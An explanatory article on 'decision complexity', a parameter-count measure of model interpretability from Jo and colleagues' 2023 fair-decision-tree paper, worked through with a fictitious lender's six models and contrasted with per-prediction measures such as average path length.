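# Decision complexity: measuring interpretability by the parameters needed for a prediction

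## How a classifier makes a prediction, and why people measure interpretability

Decision complexity measures how easily a person can follow a machine-learning model by counting the minimum number of parameters the trained model needs to make one prediction. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* as a way to compare the interpretability of different kinds of models, such as a decision tree and a neural network, without a study of human readers.

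Interpretability matters most where a model's output affects someone's liberty or money. COMPAS is a proprietary program that informs bail, parole and sentencing decisions across the United States by estimating the risk that a person will reoffend. According to Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, it could require more than 130 input variables, and typing errors in those variables influence outcomes. They add that COMPAS seems no more accurate than a very small decision tree that uses only a couple of variables. A defendant's lawyer could check the small tree by hand but not COMPAS, because its developer keeps the formula secret.

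### Basic terms

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a lender may want to classify loan applicants as "repay" or "default". The description consists of features, which are measured properties of the case. The lender might use yearly income in tens of thousands of dollars, debt in tenths of yearly income, and the number of late payments in the past two years. An applicant who earns $40,000, owes 30% of that and has paid late twice is then described by the list (4, 3, 2).

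In training, an algorithm builds or adjusts the classifier using past cases whose outcomes the lender already knows. A parameter is a quantity that training sets and the model then uses to predict, such as a weight in a sum or the threshold in a test. Settings that the user chooses before training, such as the maximum depth of a tree, are called hyperparameters.

A model class is a family of models of the same form, such as all decision trees or all logistic regressions. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) reserves "model" for the family and calls a single trained function a "predictor". It notes that the literature uses "model" loosely for the family, the trained function, and the training algorithm.

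### One applicant, six models

The lender and its numbers are fictitious, but the arithmetic is what each kind of model carries out.

A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in leaves, each of which holds a prediction. In the lender's tree, the first node tests whether the applicant has at most one late payment. If so, the applicant reaches a "repay" leaf. Otherwise, a second node tests whether debt is at most 3.5 tenths of income, leading to a "repay" leaf if it is and a "default" leaf if it isn't. The applicant (4, 3, 2) has two late payments, so the second test applies, and the tree predicts "repay" because 3 is below 3.5.

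After training, the computer stores a feature, a threshold and links to two further nodes for each testing node. It also stores the proportions of past applicants of each class who reached each node. The lender's tree has five nodes, and this applicant passes through three of them. Income plays no part in the prediction. *Understanding the decision tree structure*, a tutorial for scikit-learn, the Python library that Jo and colleagues used to train most of their models, uses a tree of the same shape. A flower of unknown species goes through two tests to one leaf, and the other two leaves do not affect its classification.

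A random forest is a collection of such trees, and Jo and colleagues grew 100 of them. The training algorithm grows each tree with some randomness so that their errors partly cancel. Suppose the lender has three trees, and the applicant reaches leaves where 90%, 40% and 45% of past applicants repaid. In *Random Forests*, Breiman gave each tree one vote, so "default" would win by two votes to one. The scikit-learn library instead averages the proportions, as described in its *Ensemble methods*, which gives 58% and a prediction of "repay". Either way, the computer stores every node of every tree, and a new applicant follows one path through each tree.

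Logistic regression has no branches. It multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant (the intercept, or bias), and turns the total into a probability:

0.5 × 4 − 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 + 1.0 = 0.4

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts a score z of 0.4 into a probability of about 0.60. That is above the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the model predicts "repay". The model consists of three coefficients and an intercept, and it uses all four for every applicant. Each number is also easy to interpret. For example, one more late payment always lowers the score by 0.4. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models by logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason.

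The method of k-nearest neighbours skips the fitting of weights and thresholds altogether. As scikit-learn's *Nearest Neighbors* explains, it builds no general model and simply stores the training data. The user chooses k, the number of neighbours. Let the lender set k to 3 and keep only five past applicants on file:

| Past applicant | Income, debt, late payments | Outcome | Distance from (4, 3, 2) |
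|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3, 1 | Repaid | 1.41 |
| B | 4, 4, 2 | Defaulted | 1.00 |
| C | 3, 3, 2 | Repaid | 1.00 |
| D | 2, 6, 4 | Defaulted | 4.12 |
| E | 8, 1, 0 | Repaid | 4.90 |

The three nearest are A, B and C. Two of them repaid, so the majority vote is "repay". The vote uses only three outcomes, but the obvious way to find the nearest three is to measure the distance to everyone on file. In a large file, an index that groups nearby cases can avoid many of those measurements. Jo and colleagues count a stored case as a "parameter", though this is open to dispute.

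A support vector machine also keeps past cases, though usually not all of them. Training fits a boundary with as wide a margin as possible between the two classes and gives each past case a weight. Cases safely beyond the margin get a weight of zero, and the model keeps only the rest, which are called support vectors. With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the model compares a new case with each support vector using exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between them. The result is 1 for identical cases and shrinks towards 0 as the distance grows. The user sets γ, which controls how fast the result shrinks, and C, which controls how heavily training penalises errors.

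With γ at 0.02 and C at 1, training on the lender's five cases gives A, B, C and D a weight of 1 each and E a weight of zero. The similarities to the new applicant are 0.96, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.71. Those who repaid count as positive and those who defaulted as negative:

0.96 − 0.98 + 0.98 − 0.71 + 0.56 = 0.81

The last term on the left is a bias. The total is positive, so the answer is again "repay". The computer must store the support vectors' feature values, their signed weights and the bias. The formula in scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* sums over every support vector for each prediction.

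The sixth model is a neural network with one hidden layer, which places a row of intermediate sums between the features and the answer. The lender's network has two such hidden units. Each computes its own weighted sum:

0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 − 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 = 0.5

−0.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.8

An activation function then transforms each sum nonlinearly. The hyperbolic tangent, a common choice, turns the two sums into 0.46 and 0.66. The output unit takes a weighted sum of these values and adds a constant, 2 × 0.46 − 1 × 0.66 + 0.1 = 0.36. The logistic function converts the result into a probability of 0.59, so the prediction is "repay".

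Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the error, as described in scikit-learn's *Neural network models (supervised)*. The result is a set of weight matrices and bias vectors, which here contain eight weights and three biases. Every prediction uses all eleven numbers. Even with so few parameters, no single weight can be interpreted as simply as a regression coefficient, because the activation function is curved and so the effect of one more late payment depends on the applicant's income and debt. Jo and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units.

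### Sparsity, simulatability and scope

Researchers have several words for what makes some of these models easier to follow than others. One is sparsity, which means having few active components. People usually measure it by counting the non-zero coefficients in a linear model or the leaves in a tree. A regression that gives income a coefficient of zero is sparser than one that uses all three features.

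Simulatability is how well a person can work through a model's calculation by hand and reach its output. Lipton's strict version requires that a person be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. Most people could do this in their heads for the lender's tree. For the support vector machine, they would need a calculator and some time, even with only four support vectors.

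Interpretability can also be global or local. A model is globally interpretable if a person can understand its whole decision rule, and locally interpretable if a person can see why it made a particular prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use a rejected loan application as an example of a local question, and suggest that global understanding matters more when the aim is science or detecting bias. A nearest-neighbour classifier can be locally interpretable without being globally interpretable, because a person can examine the three past applicants used to decide a case but can't take in all 20,000 on file.

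### Why people want a number

The direct way to find out whether people can follow a model is to test it with them. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish two ways of doing so. Experts can use the model in their real work, or lay people can attempt a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an explanation. A third option, which they call "functionally-grounded" evaluation, uses a formal property as a proxy for interpretability and involves no human subjects. This is appealing because even a simple study with human subjects takes time and money and needs ethics approval, which may be more than a machine-learning researcher can manage.

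In practice, most researchers don't test interpretability on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 128 of them, or 0.7%, tested their methods on people. The search relied on keywords in titles and abstracts, so it will have missed some studies, but Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share to only 7%. Not all of the 128 were strong. Some relied on two or three domain experts, many relied on college students, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable.

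People also measure interpretability because some studies train too many models for a panel of readers to judge. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, which took more than 700,000 training runs. It measured interpretability by the number of non-zero coefficients in linear models and the number of nodes in trees. Training algorithms can also use a numerical measure. Rudin and colleagues write the general problem as minimising the model's error plus a constant times an interpretability penalty, which the algorithm must be able to compute.

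### Why people distrust the numbers

Researchers do not agree on what a proxy for interpretability should stand for. Lipton wrote in 2016 that interpretability "has no formal technical meaning", and that the term seems to cover several distinct ideas. According to *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), it is still an open question which formal conditions make a model and its parameters interpretable. Leblanc goes further and holds that interpretability is an opinion that depends on who is judging and what they prefer, so no one can compute it objectively.

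Rudin and colleagues are more practical. They think the right definition of interpretability depends on the domain, and that there may be no single best one. For tables of meaningful features, such as a loan file, sparsity is usually part of the definition. For photographs it generally is not, since a classifier that used only a few pixels would be sparse but make no sense to anyone. They still think a measure that helps with the problem at hand is better than none. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) makes a similar argument about equations that algorithms discover in scientific data. Sparsity helps, but a short equation can still be impossible to interpret.

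Readers also differ in which models they prefer. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that domain experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque one, in which case the model with the lower count would be the wrong choice for them. They consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of models or the measure. This condition is reasonable, but the figures from Suh and colleagues suggest that researchers seldom meet it.

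The doubts are weakest when both models belong to the same class. Few people would deny that a regression with four coefficients is easier to follow than one with four hundred. Comparisons across classes are much less reliable because the units differ. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes, meaning typical example cases. The lender has the same problem when comparing a regression of four numbers with a file of five past applicants. Lipton doubted that a model's class determines how interpretable it is, since a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Billa and colleagues did 700,000 runs but compared interpretability only between linear models and between trees, because they held that it is not directly comparable across classes.

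## The definition of decision complexity and how it is counted

Jo and colleagues define decision complexity as the minimum number of parameters a trained classifier needs to make a prediction on a new datapoint (Definition 2.1). The lower the number, the more interpretable the model should be.

Decision complexity was proposed because existing measures of sparsity only allow comparisons within one class of model, so they would not help a lender choose between a decision tree and a regression. According to *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), researchers had measured the complexity of a linear model by its number of non-zero weights, a decision tree by its depth, and an if-then rule by its number of conditions.

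The need for such a comparison came from the paper's main subject, a training method called FairOCT. It searches for the most accurate decision tree of a given depth that also keeps differences in how it treats groups, such as women and men, below a chosen limit. An earlier two-page abstract by the same group, *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022), compared FairOCT only with another method of growing fair trees. All the results shown were for trees of depth 2, so neither method had an obvious advantage in interpretability, and the abstract does not mention decision complexity. The 2023 paper added regressions, forests, neural networks and other models to the comparison. Jo and colleagues introduced decision complexity to help quantify how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing a small tree over one of these models. They call this loss the price of interpretability.

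An earlier paper, *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), compares the interpretability of whole classes of models. It ranks them by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their predictions, such as what is the smallest change to a case that would flip the outcome. Decision complexity instead gives a number for each trained model, which anyone with access to the model can calculate in seconds.

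### The wording and the two claims

The word "trained" in the definition means that the count applies to one fitted model. Two trees grown from different data can have different counts, even if the same algorithm grew both. Hyperparameters, such as the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour classifier, do not add to the count.

The word "minimum" matters because a computer often stores more than it needs for a prediction. The lender's support vector machine, for example, can predict without the past applicant whose weight is zero, so only the other four count. Similarly, scikit-learn records the class proportions at every node of a tree, but a prediction needs them only at the leaves.

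The phrase "a new datapoint" is less clear, because different datapoints can use different parts of the same model. In practice, Jo and colleagues count every part that any new datapoint might need, rather than just the parts that a particular datapoint uses.

Jo and colleagues make two claims for the measure. The first is that it extends sparsity to models of different classes. Within a class, it ranks models much as the usual counts do. A tree whose tests all have two outcomes has one more leaf than it has tests, so a tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes, and ranking such trees by nodes gives the same order as ranking them by leaves. For regressions the match is close but not exact, because sparsity leaves out coefficients of zero, while Jo and colleagues count all the features. The wording of the definition favours leaving the zeros out, since a model doesn't need them to make a prediction.

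The second claim is that decision complexity captures part of simulatability. This is plausible for a regression or a neural network, because a person calculating by hand has to use every parameter for every case. A regression with 400 coefficients takes at least 400 multiplications. But the count does not reflect how hard each step is. Checking whether an applicant has more than one late payment is quick, whereas most people need a calculator to compute a hyperbolic tangent. Jo and colleagues claim only that their measure captures part of simulatability, which they rate separately.

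### Counting each kind of model

The definition does not specify what counts as a parameter in each class of model, so Jo and colleagues use a separate counting rule for each. The lender's six models from the previous section illustrate the rules.

The decision complexity of a decision tree is its number of nodes, including the leaves. The lender's tree has two tests and three leaves, so its decision complexity is 5. For a random forest, it is the total number of nodes in all the trees. If each of the lender's three trees had five nodes, the forest's decision complexity would be 15.

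For linear and logistic regression, the count is the number of features. The lender's regression uses income, debt and late payments, so it scores 3. The count leaves out the intercept, though every prediction uses it.

A k-nearest-neighbours classifier scores one for each training point, so the lender's classifier, with five past applicants on file, scores 5. It would score the same if the lender consulted one neighbour instead of three, because any of the five could be the nearest to some future applicant. A support vector machine with an RBF kernel scores one for each support vector, so the lender's machine scores 4. In both models, each stored example counts as one parameter, however many features describe it.

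For a neural network, Jo and colleagues count the connections between units, each of which carries one weight. The lender's network has three inputs, two hidden units and one output, so it has six connections from the inputs to the hidden units and two from the hidden units to the output, or 8 in total. They leave out the three biases, as they do the regression's intercept. In general, a network with F features, one hidden layer of H units and a single output has F × H + H connections.

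The lender's regression therefore scores 3, the support vector machine 4, the tree and the nearest-neighbour classifier 5 each, the network 8 and the forest 15. Some of this order is intuitive, but few people would find the support vector machine easier to follow than the tree.

### The published counts

Jo and colleagues applied these rules to models trained on three public datasets often used to study fairness. The COMPAS dataset describes 6,172 criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. Jo and colleagues used six of its features, far fewer than the COMPAS program itself could require. The Adult dataset has 12 features for each of 30,162 people from a 1994 census database, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The German dataset has 20 features for each of 1,000 people, and the task is to classify their credit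 as good or bad.

They trained on 75% of each dataset and tested on the rest, repeating the random split five times. Their results include full trees of three sizes, which represent the trees that FairOCT produces. The "decision tree" row refers to larger trees that scikit-learn grew with CART, a standard algorithm that chooses one split at a time.

| Model | What the count covers | COMPAS | Adult | German | Simulatability | Scope |
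|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree, depth 1 | Nodes | 3 | 3 | 3 | High | Global |
| Full tree, depth 2 | Nodes | 7 | 7 | 7 | High | Global |
| Full tree, depth 3 | Nodes | 15 | 15 | 15 | High | Global |
| Logistic regression | Features | 6 | 12 | 20 | Medium-High | Global |
| Decision tree (CART) | Nodes | 779 | 5,101 | 329 | Medium | Global |
| k-nearest neighbours | Training points | 4,629 | 22,621 | 750 | Medium-Low | Local |
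| Support vector machine (RBF) | Support vectors | 3,255 | 10,542 | 454 | Low | Local |
| Neural network | Connections | 700 | 1,300 | 2,100 | Low | None |
| Random forest | Nodes in all trees | 59,126 | 273,861 | 17,956 | Low | None |

Simple arithmetic reproduces more than half of these rows. A full tree has one node at the top, and each level below has twice as many nodes as the one above, ending with 2^d leaves at depth d. The total is 2^(d+1) − 1, which gives 3, 7 and 15 nodes for depths of 1, 2 and 3. These figures are the same for every dataset because the user fixes the depth. They are upper limits because Jo and colleagues assume full trees for simplicity, while FairOCT can end a branch early. The lender's tree, for example, has a depth of 2 but only five nodes instead of seven.

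For logistic regression, the count equals the number of features, so the counts are 6, 12 and 20. The neural network has one hidden layer of 100 units, so with F features it has 100F + 100 connections, which gives counts of 700, 1,300 and 2,100. Including the biases would add 101 to each of these three counts, one for each hidden unit and one for the output.

The counts for k-nearest neighbours are 75% of each dataset's size. That is 4,629 of 6,172 for COMPAS and 750 of 1,000 for German. For Adult, it is 22,621.5, which Jo and colleagues round down.

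The counts in the other three rows depend on how the training algorithm fits the data, so no formula gives them in advance. For the CART trees and the support vector machines, Jo and colleagues report averages over the models they trained.

They set the CART algorithm to leave at least three training cases in every leaf, but did not otherwise limit the trees' growth. A tree with 779 nodes has 390 leaves, so the average COMPAS tree had one leaf for about every 12 training cases. On German, the average was one leaf for every four or five. The trees in the forests were somewhat smaller, since dividing the forest counts by 100 gives about 591 nodes per tree for COMPAS, 2,739 for Adult and 180 for German.

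The support vector machines kept about 70% of the training cases on COMPAS, 47% on Adult and 61% on German. A support vector machine keeps few cases when the two classes separate cleanly, so these high shares suggest that the classes overlap a great deal, as one would expect in a task such as predicting who will reoffend.

Comparing the German and Adult columns shows what drives each count. Adult has fewer features than German (12 against 20) but 30 times as many training cases. The regression and the neural network have lower counts on Adult because their size depends on the number of features. Counts on Adult are about 15 times as high for the CART tree and the forest, and about 23 times as high for the support vector machine. As a result, the order of the models changes with the dataset. The neural network has a much higher count than the CART tree on German but a slightly lower one on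 COMPAS.

The amount of training data affects the nearest-neighbour classifier most directly. FairOCT is slow on large datasets, so Jo and colleagues trained it on only 2,700 of the Adult cases. This did not change the size of a full tree. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the same 2,700 cases would have had a decision complexity of 2,700 instead of 22,621, even though a person checking one of its predictions would still look at the same number of neighbours.

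### The ratings of simulatability and scope

Jo and colleagues chose the ratings in the last two columns of the table by judgment and gave a short reason for each. They did not test the models on readers or calculate the ratings from the counts.

They rate full trees highest for simulatability because a person can see the whole decision rule and easily trace a prediction through it. Larger CART trees have the same form but tend to grow deep, so they are rated "Medium". Logistic regression falls between the two, since a person has to do some arithmetic with the coefficients and put them in context. The labels are not very precise. For example, regression is "Medium-High" in the table but "medium" in the accompanying text.

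Nearest-neighbour classifiers can be easy to simulate with at most three features, because a person can plot the cases and look at them. All three datasets have more features than that, so Jo and colleagues rate these classifiers "Medium-Low". Support vector machines have the same difficulty, and are rated "Low". Forests are also rated "Low", because nobody can keep track of decisions spread over 100 trees. Neural networks get the same rating, because one prediction can take thousands of calculations.

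In the scope column, "None" marks models that are neither globally nor locally interpretable. Jo and colleagues give trees and regressions a global scope because their tests or coefficients show the entire rule. They give nearest-neighbour classifiers a local scope, and rate support vector machines as local by analogy, because the support vectors closest to a new case have the most influence on it. The analogy is loose because a nearest-neighbour prediction depends on a fixed number of neighbours, while a support vector machine adds up contributions from every support vector, and there were more than 10,000 of these on the Adult dataset.

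Most of these ratings are reasonable for typical models, but they describe classes of models rather than the trained models whose parameters are counted. The average CART tree has 329 nodes on German and 5,101 on Adult, yet both get "Medium" and "Global". It is hard to see how anyone could understand a tree with about 2,550 leaves as a whole, so "Global" makes more sense as a description of what trees allow in principle.

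Jo and colleagues also use the ratings, together with the counts, to order the models from most to least interpretable when they plot accuracy against fairness. On COMPAS, the counts alone would have ranked logistic regression (6) as more interpretable than the depth-2 tree (7).

### Later use of the term

The term "decision complexity" is easily confused with "decision tree complexity" in theoretical computer science, which describes a problem rather than a trained model. *On Complexity of Deterministic and Nondeterministic Decision Trees for Conventional Decision Tables* defines decision tree complexity as the lowest complexity of any tree that solves a given table of cases. A tree's complexity is that of its most complex path.

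No later paper appears to have adopted Jo and colleagues' definition of decision complexity by December 2026. Papers that cite their work do so for other reasons. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) lists FairOCT among several methods for training fair and interpretable classifiers. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) also cites Jo and colleagues, but measures the size of a tree by its number of leaves. Its algorithm minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a fixed penalty for each leaf. The paper compares trees only with other trees, so it doesn't need a measure that covers other classes of model.

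Even the group that proposed the measure seems to have made little use of it since. Four of its five members helped write *ODTlearn* (2023), which describes their software package for training optimal trees, including FairOCT. The paper's current version, which cites work from as late as 2026, calls shallow trees highly interpretable and repeats the estimate in the group's original 2023 paper of the accuracy lost by using FairOCT, but it does not mention decision complexity.

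Other researchers have used similar counts under different names. Jo and colleagues use a single number, but *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) uses several. It measures the global complexity of a tree by its depth, nodes and leaves, and separately measures the local complexity of a single prediction.

The closest parallel is *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), which compares ways of approximating a random forest with a simpler model. It reports a "number of decisions" for several kinds of models, including trees and sets of rules. In regression tasks, which predict a quantity instead of a class, the most compact method that produced a usable model needed three or four decisions, while another needed 671 in one simulation. For two of the methods, the study gives the number of "components" instead, with medians of up to 77 and 103, and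 ranks these methods on the same scale as the others. It makes the kind of comparison that decision complexity was meant for but that Billa and colleagues declined to make.

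## Counting the whole model or only what one prediction uses

A full tree of depth 3 has 15 nodes, but each new case passes through only four of them, three tests and a leaf. The definition of decision complexity asks how many parameters a classifier needs "to make a prediction on a new datapoint", which suggests counting 4, but Jo and colleagues count all 15. In their first example, they write that a tree's number of nodes corresponds to the number of times a datapoint "is routed through the tree", but this describes only the nodes on one path.

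The wording therefore allows two counts. A whole-model count covers every node, coefficient or stored case in the trained model, while a per-prediction count covers only the parts used for one input. The figure of 15 makes sense as a whole-model count, since a lender who doesn't know who will apply next has to keep every branch.

The two counts are the same for a regression and for a neural network that uses all its weights for every prediction. For trees they differ, and the gap widens as the tree grows. In a balanced tree, where all the leaves lie at nearly the same depth, doubling the number of leaves adds only one test to each path. If the average CART tree for COMPAS, which has 390 leaves, were balanced, a defendant's case would pass through eight or nine tests and a leaf, or about ten nodes. If the 100 trees in the COMPAS forest were also balanced, one prediction would use about nine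 nodes in each, or roughly 930 in total.

| Model | COMPAS, whole model | COMPAS, one prediction | German, whole model | German, one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree, depth 3 | 15 | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| Logistic regression | 6 | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| Decision tree (CART) | 779 | about 10 | 329 | about 8 |
| Neural network | 700 | 700 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Random forest | 59,126 | about 930 | 17,956 | about 760 |

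The per-prediction figures for the CART trees and the forests are estimates, because real trees are seldom balanced and some paths are much longer than others. Even so, the choice of count clearly affects which model looks more interpretable. On the German dataset, the CART tree has 16 times the decision complexity of the regression but uses fewer than half as many parts for one prediction. The forest's count is more than eight times the network's for the whole model, but only about a third of it for one prediction.

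### Two kinds of simulatability

Lipton had already noticed this problem with trees. His strict standard requires that a person be able to contemplate the entire model at once, but the number of nodes in a tree may grow much faster than the length of the path from root to leaf. He therefore suggested that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a prediction. For example, a full binary tree of depth 10 has 2,047 nodes, too many for anyone to keep in mind, but a person could trace any one case through its ten tests.

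Jo and colleagues link their measure to simulatability by arguing that a model that takes more decisions tends to be harder for people to simulate. Their argument is about computation, but for trees they measure total size.

Their explanation of the count for k-nearest neighbours has the same difficulty. They count every stored case because they care about "how a human can walk through the algorithm's decisions". This is a good reason for nearest neighbours, since a person working by hand has to measure every distance. But a person walking through a tree follows only one path. By the same standard, the CART tree for COMPAS should score about 10 instead of 779, and the forest should score the total for 100 paths.

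Even for nearest neighbours, what to count depends on what the person wants to check. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* defines the complexity of such models by the size of the relevant set of examples, and adds that the method of selecting the examples is a crucial part of it. A loan officer who trusts the computer to find the three nearest applicants has to read only three files, but to verify the selection she would have to go through every applicant's file.

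### Why the whole tree can matter

The best argument for counting the whole model is that people often want to do more than follow one prediction. They may want to check that the model behaves sensibly or predict how it will treat new cases. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) gives an example from lending. A model that grants a loan to someone without a high income should not refuse the same person after a pay rise if nothing else has changed.

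One path may not be enough to check this. Suppose a lender's tree first tests whether income is at most $50,000. An applicant who earns $40,000 goes left and reaches a "repay" leaf. With an income of $60,000, the same applicant would go right, and the original path doesn't show what happens there, so checking this one applicant means tracing a second path. To check the rule for everyone, a person has to compare the branches on both sides of every income test, which in a large tree may mean reading most of it.

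Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, raise a similar concern about explanations of single predictions. Such an explanation can't show whether the same logic applies to nearby inputs, and people who assume it does may make poor decisions. The researchers divide the inputs into regions that experts already recognise, such as surgical and non-surgical patients in intensive care, and train a network so that a small tree can approximate it within each region. A doctor then needs to understand only the tree for the relevant group of patients, which is more than one path but less than the whole model.

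A model's total size is worth reporting because people need to check the model, and this reason fits the "Global" rating that Jo and colleagues give to trees. But their definition concerns making a prediction, not checking the model. The other 770 nodes are of little use to an applicant who wants to know why the lender refused a loan.

### Average path length

The most common per-prediction count for trees is average path length, the number of tests that a typical case goes through. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, define it over a reference dataset of N cases:

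average path length = (1/N) × [PathLength(tree, x₁) + … + PathLength(tree, x_N)]

Here x₁ to x_N are the cases, and PathLength is the number of decision nodes that a case passes through. Wu and colleagues wanted to train neural networks that people could simulate. During training, they fitted a decision tree to the network's predictions, measured the tree's average path length, and added it as a penalty to the network's error. Training therefore favored networks that behave like trees with short paths. They tested this on a simple task with a curved boundary between two classes, and compared it with the usual penalties on the size of a network's weights. The usual penalties did not produce both a small tree and good predictions at any strength, but the path-length penalty did.

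They considered using the total number of nodes. They preferred path length because simulating a model means stepping through each calculation, and because a node count might penalise an accurate tree that handles most cases quickly and needs more complex logic for only a few outliers.

For example, suppose a lender's tree first tests whether an applicant has any late payments. Of 100 past applicants, 90 have none and go straight to a "repay" leaf. The other 10 enter a full subtree of depth 5, where they go through five more tests. The average path length is (90 × 1 + 10 × 6)/100 = 1.5 tests. The tree has 65 nodes: the first test, its leaf and the 63 nodes of the subtree. A full tree of depth 3 has only 15 nodes, but every applicant goes through three tests. The lender's tree is therefore simpler than the depth-3 tree by average path length but more complex by decision complexity.

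One drawback of average path length is that it depends on who applies as well as on the model. If half of next year's applicants have late payments, the average for the lopsided tree rises to 3.5, even though the tree hasn't changed. The average can also hide the cases that most need an explanation, such as the applicants refused in this example, who all go through six tests.

### Explanations from lists of rules

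A decision list is a series of if-then rules that a person or computer tries in order until one applies. A lender might use this one:

1. If the applicant has no late payments, predict "repay".
2. Otherwise, if debt is more than half of income, predict "default".
3. Otherwise, if income is above $50,000, predict "repay".
4. Otherwise, predict "default".

*Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2020) defines the size of such a list as its number of conditions plus its number of predictions, which here is 3 + 4 = 7. The paper also defines an "explanation size" for each case, meant to reflect how much a company would have to tell a customer who asked about a decision. Explaining why rule 3 applied includes explaining why rules 1 and 2 did not, so the explanation size is the number of conditions in all the rules up to and including the one that applied, plus one for the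 prediction. It is 2 for applicants who stop at rule 1, 3 for rule 2, and 4 for rules 3 and 4, since the last rule adds no condition. The paper illustrates its method with a list of the same shape and eight cases, two of which stop at each rule, so the average explanation size is 3.25, less than half the size of the list.

The rules in a decision set have no order, so a single rule that applies is enough to explain a prediction. As a result, decision lists and decision sets can rank differently on model size and explanation size. Yu and colleagues trained both on public datasets, first requiring them to fit the training data perfectly. The smallest lists had an average size of 9.1, and their explanations averaged 7.0. The smallest sets were larger, averaging 23.3, but their explanations averaged only 3.3. When the researchers allowed some errors in exchange for smaller models, lists were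 smaller on both measures. One method produced lists with an average size of 2.4 and explanations of 2.1, compared with 6.9 and 3.4 for the sets, although each average covers only the datasets that the method could handle in time.

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* suggests that the average number of conditions evaluated could be "a more honest measure" for an ordered list than its total length, because different cases need different numbers of rules. But it regards this average as a measure of the explanation more than of the model. That distinction is fair and also applies to average path length.

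### Three counts in one library

Some software, such as the Python library HUGIML, reports both kinds of count. HUGIML's *Complexity units* describes three measures. For a tree, "model units" count the leaves. "Model inspection units" count the conditions on each path from the root to a leaf, summed over all paths. "Instance inspection units" count only the conditions on the path that a given case follows. For an ordinary regression, all three equal the number of terms in use, excluding the intercept.

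| Model | Model units | Model inspection units | Instance inspection units |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's original five-node tree | 3 | 5 | 1 or 2 |
| Full tree, depth 3 | 8 | 24 | 3 |
| Balanced tree with 390 leaves | 390 | 3,388 | 8 or 9 |
| The lender's regression | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Model inspection units, which the library reports by default, grow faster than the number of nodes because they count a shared test once for every path that includes it. In the full tree of depth 3, the test at the top counts eight times. This count suits a person who reads the tree as eight separate rules, but it exaggerates the work for someone who looks at a diagram. The library reports instance inspection units for each case as well as the average, so a user can see whether a few cases have unusually long paths.

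Counting conditions is less informative when many rules contribute to the same prediction. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examines methods that add up the effects of separate rules. Each rule is readable, but several can apply to one case and push the prediction in opposite directions. A reviewer then has to work out their combined effect, and a count of conditions does not measure that effort.

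### Path-based counts in 2026

Researchers still use both kinds of count. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) uses a whole-model count called "audit load", the number of fitted units a reviewer would need to inspect to characterise the model. *Falling Trees* (2026) uses a per-prediction count called "decision sparsity", the expected number of decisions for a random example. The paper averages this count over all the trees that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, and measures how lopsided the trees are with a separate index.

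In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) applied average path length to programs that play Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and fights enemies. An earlier system, NUDGE, chooses each move with a list of 16 rules containing 46 conditions. They calculated that it needs an average of 23.56 checks per decision. Their own system, NEXUS, uses rules only to choose a goal, such as surfacing for oxygen, and leaves the moves to neural networks. One version has four rules with four conditions and needs an average of 3 checks. Another has two rules with three conditions and needs 2.5, but a neural network makes the final choice when several goals are possible.

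The improvement is smaller than these figures suggest. Emunds and colleagues state that they count only the rules and not the neural networks, so much of the complexity has moved to a part of the system they don't measure. They also average over possible paths, not over game situations, so a rule that rarely applies counts as much as one that applies constantly. They allow for shortcuts in NEXUS, but for NUDGE they count every condition in each rule that fails, although a person could stop at the first false one. If every failed rule failed at its first condition, NUDGE's average would be about 10.4. They have not yet tested whether people find NEXUS easier to understand.

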